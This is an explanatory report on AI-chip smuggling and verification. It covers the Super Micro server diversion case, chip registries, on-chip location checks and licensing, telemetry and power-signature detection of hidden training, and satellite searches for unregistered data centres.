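In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a Southeast Asian company, identified only as "Company-1", bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be their final user. It also alleges that at least $510 million of servers went to China within a few weeks in April and May 2025.

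As Company-1's purchases grew, Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits, according to Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which summarises the indictment. Prosecutors say that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted and that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor.

The defendants also allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of non-working copies of the real servers ("dummies"), which Super Micro's auditors inspected in August 2025. Before a US Commerce Department inspection that December, Sun and another broker allegedly put labels and serial-number stickers on some of the same dummies, and surveillance cameras recorded them doing so.

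Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that the stickers came from the real servers. The Justice Department didn't specify their source in its announcement. The source matters for a registry because genuine serial numbers would match the sales records, while invented ones would fail a lookup.

The $510 million is about a fifth of what Company-1 bought. If the servers cost roughly the same, the bottom row of the table applies, and 14 random checks are enough as long as each one exposes a substitute. An auditor who tried to switch on 14 randomly chosen servers would therefore have had about a 95% chance of finding at least one dummy. Comparing stickers with a list could have missed all the dummies, even if the auditor had checked every server.

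The case also suggests an easier test, which is to compare an owner's chip purchases with the electricity available to run them. *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports* (AsiaOne) relays a Bloomberg report in which unnamed sources identify Company-1 as OBON Corp of Bangkok. US officials say that OBON lacked the data-centre capacity its purchases required, about 100 megawatts, according to *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026). Nvidia disputes that this was a red flag.

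The officials' figure is plausible. The 141,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI attributes to the case would need roughly 140 megawatts, or somewhat less if many of the chips were newer and more efficient. If a registry recorded the power supply at each declared address, officials could spot such a mismatch before anyone visited. A mismatch wouldn't prove diversion, because a buyer may store servers while a data centre is under construction. The buyer can also lie about capacity. Prosecutors allege that Chang helped produce false leases for this purpose, so officials would need to confirm the figures with the landlord or the electricity company.

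Much of this account remains an allegation, and the people and companies involved are in different legal positions:

| Person or company | Legal position |
| --- | --- |
| Sun | Pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts; sentencing due in September 2027 |
| Liaw | Pleaded not guilty; trial due to start on 2 November 2026 |
| Chang | A fugitive when Sun pleaded guilty |
| Super Micro | Not a defendant; says the people involved deceived it |
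| OBON | Not a defendant in the March indictment; identified by unnamed sources |
| Alibaba | Not a defendant in the March indictment; named in the press as a final customer, which it denies |

Sun pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The plea establishes his own guilt on those counts, but it does not prove the case against Liaw or Chang, or every detail in the indictment.

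### Tracing a rack in Shanghai

Serial numbers can also help after the chips have moved. In November 2026 Bloomberg reporters examined loan filings from a Shanghai bank. The filings showed that the company Shanghai Shuoyao had borrowed 96 million yuan (about $14 million) against a GB300 NVL72 rack in a Shanghai data centre, and they included the rack's serial number. The United States has never allowed exports of these chips to China without a licence.

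Reporters typed the rack's serial number into a public warranty database, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. The database listed the manufacturer as Gigabyte Technology, a Taiwanese company, and gave a model name that matched Gigabyte's GB300 rack. Gigabyte declined to tell the reporters who had bought the rack or when, citing company policy. Nobody has publicly established how the rack reached Shanghai.

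A registry would help with the question that Gigabyte refused to answer. It would show the first buyer and any later transfers that the parties declared, but no owner after the last one to file a report. Even without a registry, Taiwan's government might be able to order Gigabyte to disclose the sale, though a foreign government would need Taiwan's help.

The 72 chips in this one rack, at about 2.2 H100-equivalents each, equal nearly 160 H100s, about ten times the size at which the draft treaty would require registration. The trace is evidence that restricted hardware reached China, but it does not show that anyone hid a data centre. Local media had described the site as designed for as many as 800,000 servers, and the companies there had told lenders about their equipment.

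The method also depends on someone recording the serial number where an outsider can find it. A lender has a reason to record it, because it needs to know which machine it can seize if the borrower doesn't pay. An actor who buys the chips without borrowing doesn't have to give a lender their serial numbers.

Another company at this site, Shanghai Kezhan, disclosed 32 servers with Nvidia H200 chips but gave no serial numbers, so the reporters could not look up individual machines. The model names suggested that Gigabyte made the servers.

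The evidence for an earlier delivery to Kezhan comes from customs data. In May 2025 the company received an $11 million shipment from Malaysia. The paperwork listed the goods as "storage chassis", housings for storage equipment, but the product code was for computing servers. The roughly 42 units were priced at $264,108 each, which is too expensive for storage chassis but within the range for servers with Nvidia's H100-generation chips. The shipment plausibly contained AI servers, but the customs data don't identify a specific machine whose sale a manufacturer could trace.

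## Location checks, licences and telemetry on the chip

A registry relies on what owners declare. Researchers have also proposed building checks into the chip itself. These would measure the chip's distance from a known point to check its location, stop it from working unless its licence is renewed, or use its power draw and other readings to tell whether it is training a model.

### Measuring distance by delay

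*Location verification* puts a limit on where a chip can be, based on how long it takes to answer a signed message. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe the procedure, which adds a timer to the signed identity check that a registry can use:

1. A "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a random message, the challenge.
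2. The chip signs the challenge and sends it back, and the server records how long the reply took.
3. Servers elsewhere repeat the test. The chip must be somewhere inside all of their distance limits.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 km a second, and the message has to go there and back, so:

**maximum distance = 200,000 km per second × round-trip time ÷ 2**

A reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 km. It is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight, network equipment adds delay and the chip needs time to sign. For the same reasons, a slow reply doesn't prove that a chip is far away.

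This is often enough to settle which country a chip is in. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be in China, because even the island of Hainan is about 1,900 km away. Even radio signals, which travel at about 300,000 km a second, could cover only 1,500 km each way in that time. Ruling out China is harder from Hanoi, which is roughly 140 km from the Chinese border, because the reply would have to arrive within about 1.4 milliseconds. O'Gara and colleagues suggest using satellite signals to locate chips near a restricted country, although the owner would probably have to install an antenna.

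The method can't identify a building. Even a one-millisecond reply shows only that the chip is within 100 km of the server, an area about the size of Belgium. Using several servers can narrow that down, but not to an address. Chips moved from a registered data centre to a warehouse across town would probably still pass the check. The method is therefore better at catching illegal exports than at finding an unregistered site in the same country.

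O'Gara and colleagues worry more about replies that arrive too fast than about slow ones. If a reply is too slow to rule out a restricted country, the regulator can assume the chip is there. But a server that converts delay into distance using averages for ordinary internet traffic will underestimate the distance to a chip with an unusually direct connection. Using the physical speed limit instead avoids this error but widens the circle of possible locations. The chip's key must also stay secret, as in a registry's identity check.

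Some existing chips could already support location checks. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration on Nvidia H100s that used the chips' built-in ability to prove their identity.

### Chips that need a licence to run

*Offline licensing* requires a chip's owner to keep renewing a licence, a small digital file that allows a fixed amount of computation. The chip can check the licence without staying connected to the internet. A meter on the chip counts the computation it does, and when the allowance runs out, the chip shuts down or slows until it receives a new licence.

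The provider signs each licence, and the chip checks the signature against a key stored in memory that the owner can't change. Each licence names one chip, so the owner can't use it on others. It also carries a higher number than the previous licence, so the owner can't reuse an old one. O'Gara and colleagues point to a commercial precedent in Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy licences for certain chip functions.

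If an owner stops cooperating, a chip that needs a licence becomes useless once its allowance runs out, even if nobody finds the building. Location verification only raises suspicion, since a chip that doesn't answer a check can go on training.

The amount of work each licence allows determines how much training a thief could still do. If someone diverted 2,000 H100s just after the owner had renewed them for 30 days of work, the chips could still perform about 2 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation, twice the draft treaty's limit for new training. To keep them below the limit, each licence would have to cover less than 15 days, or less than seven hours if 100,000 chips were diverted. Short licences would require every lawful owner to renew often, and a failure at the licence provider could stop their data centres.

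The technology is also years away. Ansari rates on-chip metering as still needing research and cites an assessment that found no working prototype. The H100 already has counters for its operations, but they were built for debugging, not to resist tampering, and software can access them through the firmware. One design for the extra circuitry would spread 10,000 small security blocks across the chip but take up less than 1% of an H100's area.

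Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, plus four years for the new chips to become widespread enough. If chipmakers had started at the end of 2026, the chips would reach that point between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

### Recognising training from a chip's readings

*Telemetry* means the readings that a chip or server reports about itself, such as power, temperature and utilisation. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether these readings alone can show that a GPU (the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI) is training a model. Their software took nine readings a second, including memory use, clock speed and data transfer, without inspecting the model or its data.

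The researchers collected data from 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia GPU models, ranging from a laptop GPU to the B200. The runs covered about 150 workloads (the paper's counts vary from 149 to 162). Of the runs, 867 were training, including 421 in which the researchers tried to disguise the training. The other 537 were inference or other work, such as scientific computing and cryptocurrency mining.

The resulting classifier was 98.2% accurate and wrongly flagged about 3% of other work as training. Its accuracy was above 99% on GPU models that were missing from its training data.

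Accuracy against deliberate evasion matters more here. Ansari noted in April 2026 that nobody had tested this systematically. Rahman and Tajdari ran five rounds in which they invented new disguises and then retrained the classifier to catch them. They also tested each of the 20 families of disguise on a classifier that had never seen that family:

| Setting | Unfamiliar disguised training detected |
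| --- | --- |
| Servers with several GPUs | 98–100% |
| One GPU, average of 14 families | about 94% |
| One GPU, evader had studied the classifier's inner workings | 43–87% |

The multi-GPU result is encouraging, and it is the one relevant to large training runs. But the servers had at most eight GPUs, and the researchers acted as both evader and monitor. All the experiments together used about 117 GPU-hours, whereas the middle site's 100-day run would use 4.8 million. A long run gives a monitor many more chances to detect it, though a disguise that works once may keep working.

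Rahman and Tajdari also argue that physical constraints give the detector an advantage. A model needs about three times as much computation to learn from a piece of text as to just process it, and an evader can't remove that extra work without giving up the training. Power draw alone doesn't prove that a chip is training, however, because a chip that answers three times as many requests may use just as much energy.

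False alarms could be a problem in a large data centre. If the 3% rate held for 10,000 chips that were all doing inference, the classifier would flag about 300 of them. A regulator could raise the threshold for an alarm, but would then miss more real training.

All these results assume that the readings are genuine. Rahman and Tajdari require that an owner who might cheat can't alter the readings on the chip, replace them on the way to the regulator, or swap the monitoring software for a more lenient version. They leave it to others to provide the hardware that would guarantee this.

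Cloud companies can take their own readings, because a customer who rents chips normally controls neither the machine's underlying software nor its hardware. The classifier could therefore help sooner with rented chips in declared data centres than with smuggled chips in hidden ones.

### What Nvidia offers

Nvidia has privately demonstrated software that estimates a chip's location from its communication delay with Nvidia's servers, according to *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips*, a Reuters report from December 2025. An Nvidia official described the accuracy as similar to that of other internet-based services. That month Nvidia announced the software as an optional service that customers would install themselves to monitor large numbers of chips.

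Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service became generally available in May 2026 and is free to owners of the company's data-centre chips. A small program on each server sends telemetry to Nvidia's cloud but can't change the server's settings. On the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, the service can also use signed evidence from the chip to confirm that the chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration.

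That check doesn't cover the H100 or H200, which are from the earlier Hopper generation. The H100 demonstration suggests that the obstacle may be the service rather than the chip. The release notes in Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* documentation list new basic support for the older A100 and new inventory reports that Nvidia signs digitally. These reports can cover only machines that the customer has enrolled.

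On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would make the service compulsory for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The neoclouds would use it to confirm the identity and location of their chips in US export audits. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*.

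In its announcement, Nvidia gave no start date and did not specify exactly how it would check location, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia also disclosed no penalties for companies that fail to comply.

Nvidia has some leverage over companies that want to buy more chips. A US reseller with a business in Malaysia told Martin that it would adopt the tool if that helped its customers get approval, but people who buy from smugglers don't ask Nvidia for approval.

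### What the checks would show at an unregistered site

Each of these mechanisms needs a chip built or updated for the purpose, secrets the owner can't copy, and some way to exchange messages with a verifier. They differ in what happens when the owner cuts the chip off:

| Mechanism | If the owner cuts off contact | State at the end of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Location verification | No reply; the chip keeps working | Demonstrated on H100s; optional for most Nvidia customers |
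| Offline licensing | The chip stops when its allowance runs out | Research stage |
| Telemetry classifier | No readings; the chip keeps working | Tested, but without protection against a dishonest owner |

An actor who bought 2,000 H100s informally in 2026 would have chips with no licence meter. Nobody could make that actor install Fleet Intelligence, and the chips could train without contacting a landmark server. All three mechanisms would probably reveal nothing during the training run.

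Location checks could help earlier, when chips are diverted. In the unconfirmed DeepSeek case, a daily check would have shown within about a day that the inspected chips had stopped responding, but not where they had gone.

### How much silence reveals

Chips also stop reporting for innocent reasons, such as being in storage, under repair or switched off. Some data centres keep their machines off the internet for security, which O'Gara and colleagues list as an unsolved problem for location verification. Monitoring software also fails. Nvidia's release notes describe one bug that stopped a server from sending its initial inventory when the software could not detect one of its GPUs, and another that blocked reports when a driver froze.

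Suppose a share *d* of all chips has been diverted and every one of those is silent, while a share *s* of the other chips is silent for innocent reasons. Then:

**share of silent chips that are diverted = d ÷ (d + (1 − d) × s)**

The table applies this to a million chips, of which 2,000 have gone to an unregistered site.

| Innocent chips that are silent | Silent chips in total | Share of silent chips that are diverted |
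| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 101,800 | 2% |
| 1% | about 12,000 | 17% |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | 67% |

If one in ten innocent chips is silent, investigators would have to examine about 50 silent chips to find each diverted one. If only one innocent chip in a thousand is silent, most of the silent chips are diverted. A regulator can therefore make silence a better sign of diversion by getting honest owners to report repairs and to switch on stored chips for an occasional check.

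If 2,000 chips belonging to one owner stop reporting in the same week, that is much more suspicious than 2,000 isolated failures around the world. The cause could still be a power cut or a move to a new building, but the owner should be able to prove that. Nvidia records when each machine last made contact, so the data needed to spot such a pattern exist for enrolled chips. Customers can have machines that haven't reported for a long time removed from the active list automatically, but the service keeps a record of the removals.

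These methods apply only to chips that someone expects to report. Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Even if 100,000 of them were as powerful as a B300, they would amount to about 220,000 H100-equivalents, or 1% of the world total implied by Epoch AI's figures. The chips that make up the other 99% don't normally report to this service.

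### The Chip Security Act

The US Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking for exported chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and members of both parties sponsored a matching bill in the House. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the requirements as new, untested and potentially unworkable.

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, says, however, that Nvidia's representatives told him in private that of course they could track the chips. He says they never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

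By November 2026 the Act was part of the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December the last of the lawmakers whose approval it needed agreed to include it in the final version, according to unnamed sources quoted in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. It was not yet law because Congress still had to pass the defence bill, though Congress has passed one every year for the last half century.

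The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require advanced AI chips sent abroad to have a mechanism for tracking location or monitoring inventory. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

How much this adds depends on the method chipmakers use. Infobae describes three options in the bill: site inspections, sworn statements from companies, and signals from the chip. Signals are the hardest to evade, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, found in September 2026 that they are also the cheapest. If a chipmaker relied on inspections, its inspectors could be shown dummy servers, as Super Micro's auditors allegedly were.

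As described, the requirement covers exports, so it would do little about chips bought and hidden inside the United States. It also wouldn't disable diverted chips. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require operators of advanced chips to hold a licence and each chip to verify that licence before connecting.

### The dispute over back doors

Critics of on-chip controls worry that a government or a hacker could use them as a back door, a hidden way into a system, to spy on a chip's owner or switch the chip off. When Nvidia announced its monitoring service in December 2025, it said its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or back doors. China has warned Nvidia against adding security vulnerabilities to its products, according to Parameter's *Can new tracking software end the 160 million smuggling crisis*.

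Nvidia replies that the program customers install only reads data, and that anyone can inspect its source code. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* adds that Nvidia could not use the service to switch off chips it found in China. Foster's bill would also locate chips without disabling them.

This largely addresses worries about a kill switch, but less so those about surveillance. A Chinese company that installed Fleet Intelligence would still send an American company data on where its chips are and how heavily they are used. A simple location check reveals much less, because the server needs only the chip's identity and response time. A government that objects to telemetry might accept a location check.

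Offline licensing is much harder to defend on these grounds, because its purpose is to switch chips off. A country that depended on foreign licences would give the provider power over its data centres. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that buyers might still benefit, since reliable controls could persuade exporters to sell to countries they would otherwise restrict. They also suggest that several parties could issue licences jointly, which might stop any one government from shutting down another's chips.

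Nvidia's reassurance that owners can inspect the program and decide whether to install it also makes enforcement harder, because those owners can remove it unless a contract or law forbids that. Parameter reports that Chinese officials have blocked domestic technology companies from buying Nvidia hardware after national security reviews. If those companies switch to Chinese chips, American tracking rules will cover fewer of the chips that could end up at an unregistered site.

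## Finding the building: power, heat, satellite images and site visits

An owner can stop a chip from reporting its location, but the chip still needs electricity. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, which the operator must remove from the building. Investigators with no serial number and no signal from the chips can therefore look for the building, using electricity records, satellite images and site visits.

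### How the three sites compare with ordinary buildings

The table uses assumed values of one kilowatt per H100 and about one kilowatt per square metre for midday sunlight. The floor areas are scaled from Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of about 2,000 square metres for a 10-megawatt site.

| Signal | 16 H100s | 2,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity demand | 16 kW, like 13 US homes | 2 MW, like a large hospital | 100 MW, like a large factory |
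| Grid connection | Existing supply is usually enough | New or larger supply, unless the building already had one | Probably its own substation |
| Waste heat | Midday sun on 16 m² of roof | Midday sun on 2,000 m² of roof | Midday sun on 100,000 m² of roof |
| Cooling plant | Ordinary air conditioning | Chillers like those on a hotel | Rows of cooling towers |
| Building | A small room | About 400 m² | About 20,000 m² |
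| Does it stand out? | No | Rarely | Yes, though perhaps not as an AI site |

Data centres use power more evenly than most commercial buildings, whose demand rises and falls over the day. But cold stores, telephone exchanges, cryptocurrency mines and many factories also run day and night. A site's power capacity isn't enough to identify it as a data centre either. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each, which is not far below the largest example site.

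A request for a grid connection can give earlier warning than the site's electricity use. If the middle site needs a new 2-megawatt supply, the electricity company will have a name, an address and a date before the chips start running. There will be no such request if the building already has a large supply or the operator generates power on site. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that policies encouraging data centres to supply their own power may make on-site generation look normal.

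Heat is a weak signal for the middle site. An analyst using a daytime infrared image would have to separate the site's 2 megawatts from the sunlight that nearby roofs and car parks absorb. A night image avoids this problem but still shows bakeries, laundries and heated greenhouses. The largest site gives off far more heat, but cooling towers release much of it in water vapour, so its surfaces may look cooler than its power use would suggest. Infrared is probably more useful for checking whether a known building is running than for finding an unknown one.

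Koopmanschap and Barten regard the cooling plant as the main feature that distinguishes a data centre from other buildings. A 10-megawatt site typically has tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers beside a fairly small building. This is unusual because only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

Cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 megawatts, so the middle site would probably use air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on a roof or concrete pad. Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have them too. Even a site with 100 H100s, six times the size of the smallest example, fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units of the kind used in 43% of US commercial buildings.

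### What permits and images reveal about the largest sites

Epoch AI keeps a catalogue of the largest AI data centres. Its researchers collect candidates from public sources and earlier studies, then confirm the details with building permits, company documents and satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the facilities in the catalogue hold roughly 3 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, or about 15%.

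The other 85% are not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI looked only for large facilities. It also traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, though not always to a specific building. It attributes 1.1 million of the remaining chips to China, and about 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

Koopmanschap and Barten think around a million chips would remain unaccounted for after further tracing. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. This limit doesn't rule out much, since a million chips would fill ten of the largest example sites.

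The catalogue is also a poor test of how well investigators could find a hidden site. Most operators of large data centres apply for permits and publicise their projects, which gives Epoch AI a list of places to check. Without permits or publicity, researchers would have to search the images for candidates. Koopmanschap and Barten think a 100-megawatt site would still be difficult to conceal, but they don't think anyone could be fully confident that none exists.

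### The data centres planned in western China

In July 2025 Bloomberg published an investigation of data centres planned in Xinjiang and Qinghai, in western China, based on investment approvals, tenders and company filings. In the last quarter of 2024, local governments had approved 39 projects that together called for more than 115,000 Nvidia H100s and H200s, which US rules barred from China. By June 2025 at least seven of the projects were under construction or had secured tenders for AI computing services, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*.

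About 80,500 of the chips were meant for one state-owned complex in Yiwu County, Xinjiang, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. At one kilowatt each, they would draw about 80 megawatts, close to the draw of the largest example site. The energy company Nyocor planned a first phase of 250 servers with about 2,000 H100s, as many as the middle example site. It intended to lease them to a computing company called Infinigence AI, according to The Decoder's *Bloomberg*.

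Bloomberg had less on-the-ground evidence. It confirmed that a data centre was under construction on the outskirts of Yiwu, according to Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers*. That headline overstates the evidence, because the documents showed what companies planned to install, not what they had bought. The Decoder reports that the documents did not explain how the companies would obtain the chips, and that Bloomberg found no direct evidence of centralised purchasing.

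People familiar with the US government's smuggling investigations told Bloomberg at the time that they had not known about plans on this scale and doubted that any network could smuggle more than 100,000 advanced chips. US officials estimated that about 25,000 restricted Nvidia chips had reached China. Nvidia responded, according to RCR Wireless, that a company asking for restricted chips online was a long way from having a working data centre.

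Dent, relaying a later Bloomberg report, says that by October 2026 officials believed China had smuggled in at least 115,000 chips. This undermines the earlier doubts about what smugglers could deliver. But the figure covers the whole country and doesn't show that any of the chips went to Yiwu or the other western sites.

In November the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that China had more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware, and claimed that the US Commerce Department had reached a similar conclusion. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converts this to between 1.5 million and 2.1 million chips, depending on the model. If newer chips are weighted by their greater computing power, either figure would exceed the top of Epoch AI's range for the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis did not publish a chip count, so its estimate is hard to check.

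Satellite images could have shown whether the complex at Yiwu had been finished and whether it had enough cooling for 80,000 chips. They couldn't have shown whether the chips inside were Huawei's or smuggled Nvidia ones, because halls full of either look much the same from above. Reporters found the restricted rack in Shanghai through a loan filing, not an image. According to Business Standard's *Nvidia's Blackwell chips found at China data centre linked to Alice Huang* (2026), such racks can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, and Nvidia's chief executive once claimed they were too big to smuggle.

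The Chinese authorities had approved the western sites, so the investigation was not a search for hidden buildings.

### Where facility searches stop working

Koopmanschap and Barten use the term "enforcement breaking point" for the size below which a policy stops being effective. For finding hidden facilities, they put it at about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 megawatts. Data centres above that size are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them, but detection quickly becomes harder below it.

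Their main evidence comes from a program that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four smaller ones, of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The middle site, at 2 megawatts, is within the range that the program missed. The change in cooling equipment at around 5 to 10 megawatts is a plausible reason for the result.

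Four missed buildings are too few to establish a precise limit. The sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the program might start to work anywhere in that gap. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Concealment could also raise the limit, and they don't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

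A search that found every site above 10 megawatts could still miss serious violations. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP for new training in three days and the EU threshold of 10^25 in about a month. In 100 days they could perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that the search will eventually become intractable, because better algorithms and chips let ever smaller sites train the same model. If, hypothetically, algorithms alone halved the computing needed each year, then a little over three years from now 10,000 H100s could train in 100 days a model that takes the largest example site 100 days today. The middle site could do the same less than six years from now.

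Monitoring registered sites and tracking new chips are less vulnerable to this trend, because inspectors can follow each chip individually, however few an actor needs. If a registry captured every new chip, governments would have to search for hidden buildings only once, when the agreement began. If actors can still buy chips through informal channels, governments have to keep searching. Koopmanschap and Barten still don't conclude that researchers should concentrate on finding buildings, because work on the other two problems may make more progress.

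### Searching 20,000 buildings for five sites

As with chips that stop reporting, most alarms are false when real cases are rare. In a hypothetical country, 20,000 buildings draw about as much power as the middle site, and five of them are hidden AI sites. A test there, based on power records and images, detects 90% of the hidden sites and wrongly flags 1% of the other buildings.

On average, the test would flag 4.5 of the 5 hidden sites and about 200 of the 19,995 ordinary buildings:

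**share of flagged buildings that are hidden sites = 4.5 ÷ (4.5 + 200) = about 2%**

The result is so low because there are about 4,000 ordinary buildings for every hidden site. For half the flagged buildings to be hidden sites, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.02%.

The number of similar buildings makes a large difference. The next table keeps the same hypothetical test and the same five hidden sites:

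| Buildings of similar power draw | Ordinary buildings flagged | Share of flagged buildings that are hidden sites |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 10 | 31% |
| 20,000 | 200 | 2% |
| 1 million | 10,000 | less than 0.1% |

These rows roughly match actual numbers of buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts. They infer that between 1,325 and 30,000 are above 1 megawatt, not counting hospitals and cold stores. At 100 kilowatts, an AI site would resemble millions of commercial customers in the United States alone. The table overstates how well searches for small sites would work, because it assumes that the test works equally well at every size.

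A 2% hit rate can still be useful, because the test has cut 20,000 buildings to about 205. A domestic government could eliminate many of those by checking tax records or asking the electricity company what the customer does, and inspectors could visit the rest. A foreign government has fewer options, and at a 2% hit rate it would quickly use up any challenge inspections it was allowed. The test also has a 41% chance of missing at least one of the five sites, assuming the misses are independent.

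A second test helps a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. With the same accuracy, it would leave about four hidden sites and two ordinary buildings. But two tests can easily make the same mistake. A cold store has both a steady power load and large cooling equipment, so a test for either might flag it. If the second test also flagged 20% of the ordinary buildings flagged by the first, only about 9% of the remaining buildings would be hidden sites.

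Drones can take sharper pictures of the flagged buildings than satellites can, but these pictures also show only the outside. Sensors placed nearby can pick up vibration or noise from cooling equipment, or electromagnetic signals from computers. Koopmanschap and Barten regard these sensors as a way to confirm a suspicion, since someone has to know where to put them. The sensors could be especially useful for an underground site, which satellites can't see.

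### Recognising training from a building's power

Rapid changes in a building's power use can reveal training, though its average power use can't. When many chips train one model together, they compute at the same time and then exchange results, drawing less power during the exchange. This cycle repeats about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls with it. Chips that answer users' requests don't follow a shared cycle like this.

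Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, developed a test that looks for this rhythm:

1. A meter on the building's electricity supply records the power for five minutes.
2. Software divides the recording into 36 overlapping pieces, each 16 seconds long, and measures the strength of each frequency in each piece.
3. The software searches for a strong frequency that continues from one piece to the next. It allows some drift, because one slow chip can hold up all the others, but large jumps reduce the score.

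**score = (sum of the strengths − sum of the jumps) ÷ number of pieces**

Strength here is the natural logarithm of a frequency's power relative to the typical level in that piece. A jump of one sixteenth of a hertz (cycle per second) lowers the score by one point. If the best score exceeds a threshold, the software reports training. Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of simulated recordings without a large training run would exceed it.

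They then tried the test on simulated data centres whose operators did not try to hide training. It detected all the runs when the rhythm was steady or drifted moderately, and 96% when the drift was greatest. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of steady runs but only 23% when the rhythm drifted by 0.4 hertz.

The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33%. Electricity companies' billing meters typically record use every 15 minutes or less often, so their data can show an even load but not this rhythm. But a suitable meter can be simple, and a verifier could clamp one onto an existing cable.

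Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight general ways of disguising the rhythm, most of which had little effect. The most effective hid up to 73% of the five-minute recordings from the test. Over a full day, the test still caught 87% of runs disguised this way, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run. Nearly all of the remaining 13% would have gone undetected even with longer monitoring.

However, in a small experiment, the disguise increased the computing needed to train a model to the same standard by 93%. The model had only 30 million parameters (adjustable numbers), far fewer than current leading models. If the increase held for larger models, the middle site would need about 193 days to do what it could otherwise do in 100, which would give investigators more time to find it.

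Kimpson and colleagues simulated all the power recordings. They based the simulated training on published measurements, but they built their own model of inference and have not checked it against a working data centre. The test also detects a repeating cycle, which other work can produce, including some kinds of inference. Equipment that smooths a building's power use could remove the signal before it reaches the meter. Some data centres may install it to protect the grid, and the verifier would then need a meter closer to the chips.

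If the results hold on real hardware, the test would largely settle whether a registered site that claims to run only inference is also training a large model. But the verifier must know where the site is and be able to install a secure meter there. An unregistered site would have no such meter, so training could continue there without anyone recording its pattern of power use.

A government could in theory fit fast meters to all 20,000 buildings in the hypothetical country. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% after a day, the meters would flag about 20 ordinary buildings along with the five hidden sites, assuming none of the five disguised its training. One flagged building in five would then be a hidden site, instead of one in 45. But Kimpson and colleagues measured that false-alarm rate on simulated data centres, and factory machines may also repeat a cycle about once a second.

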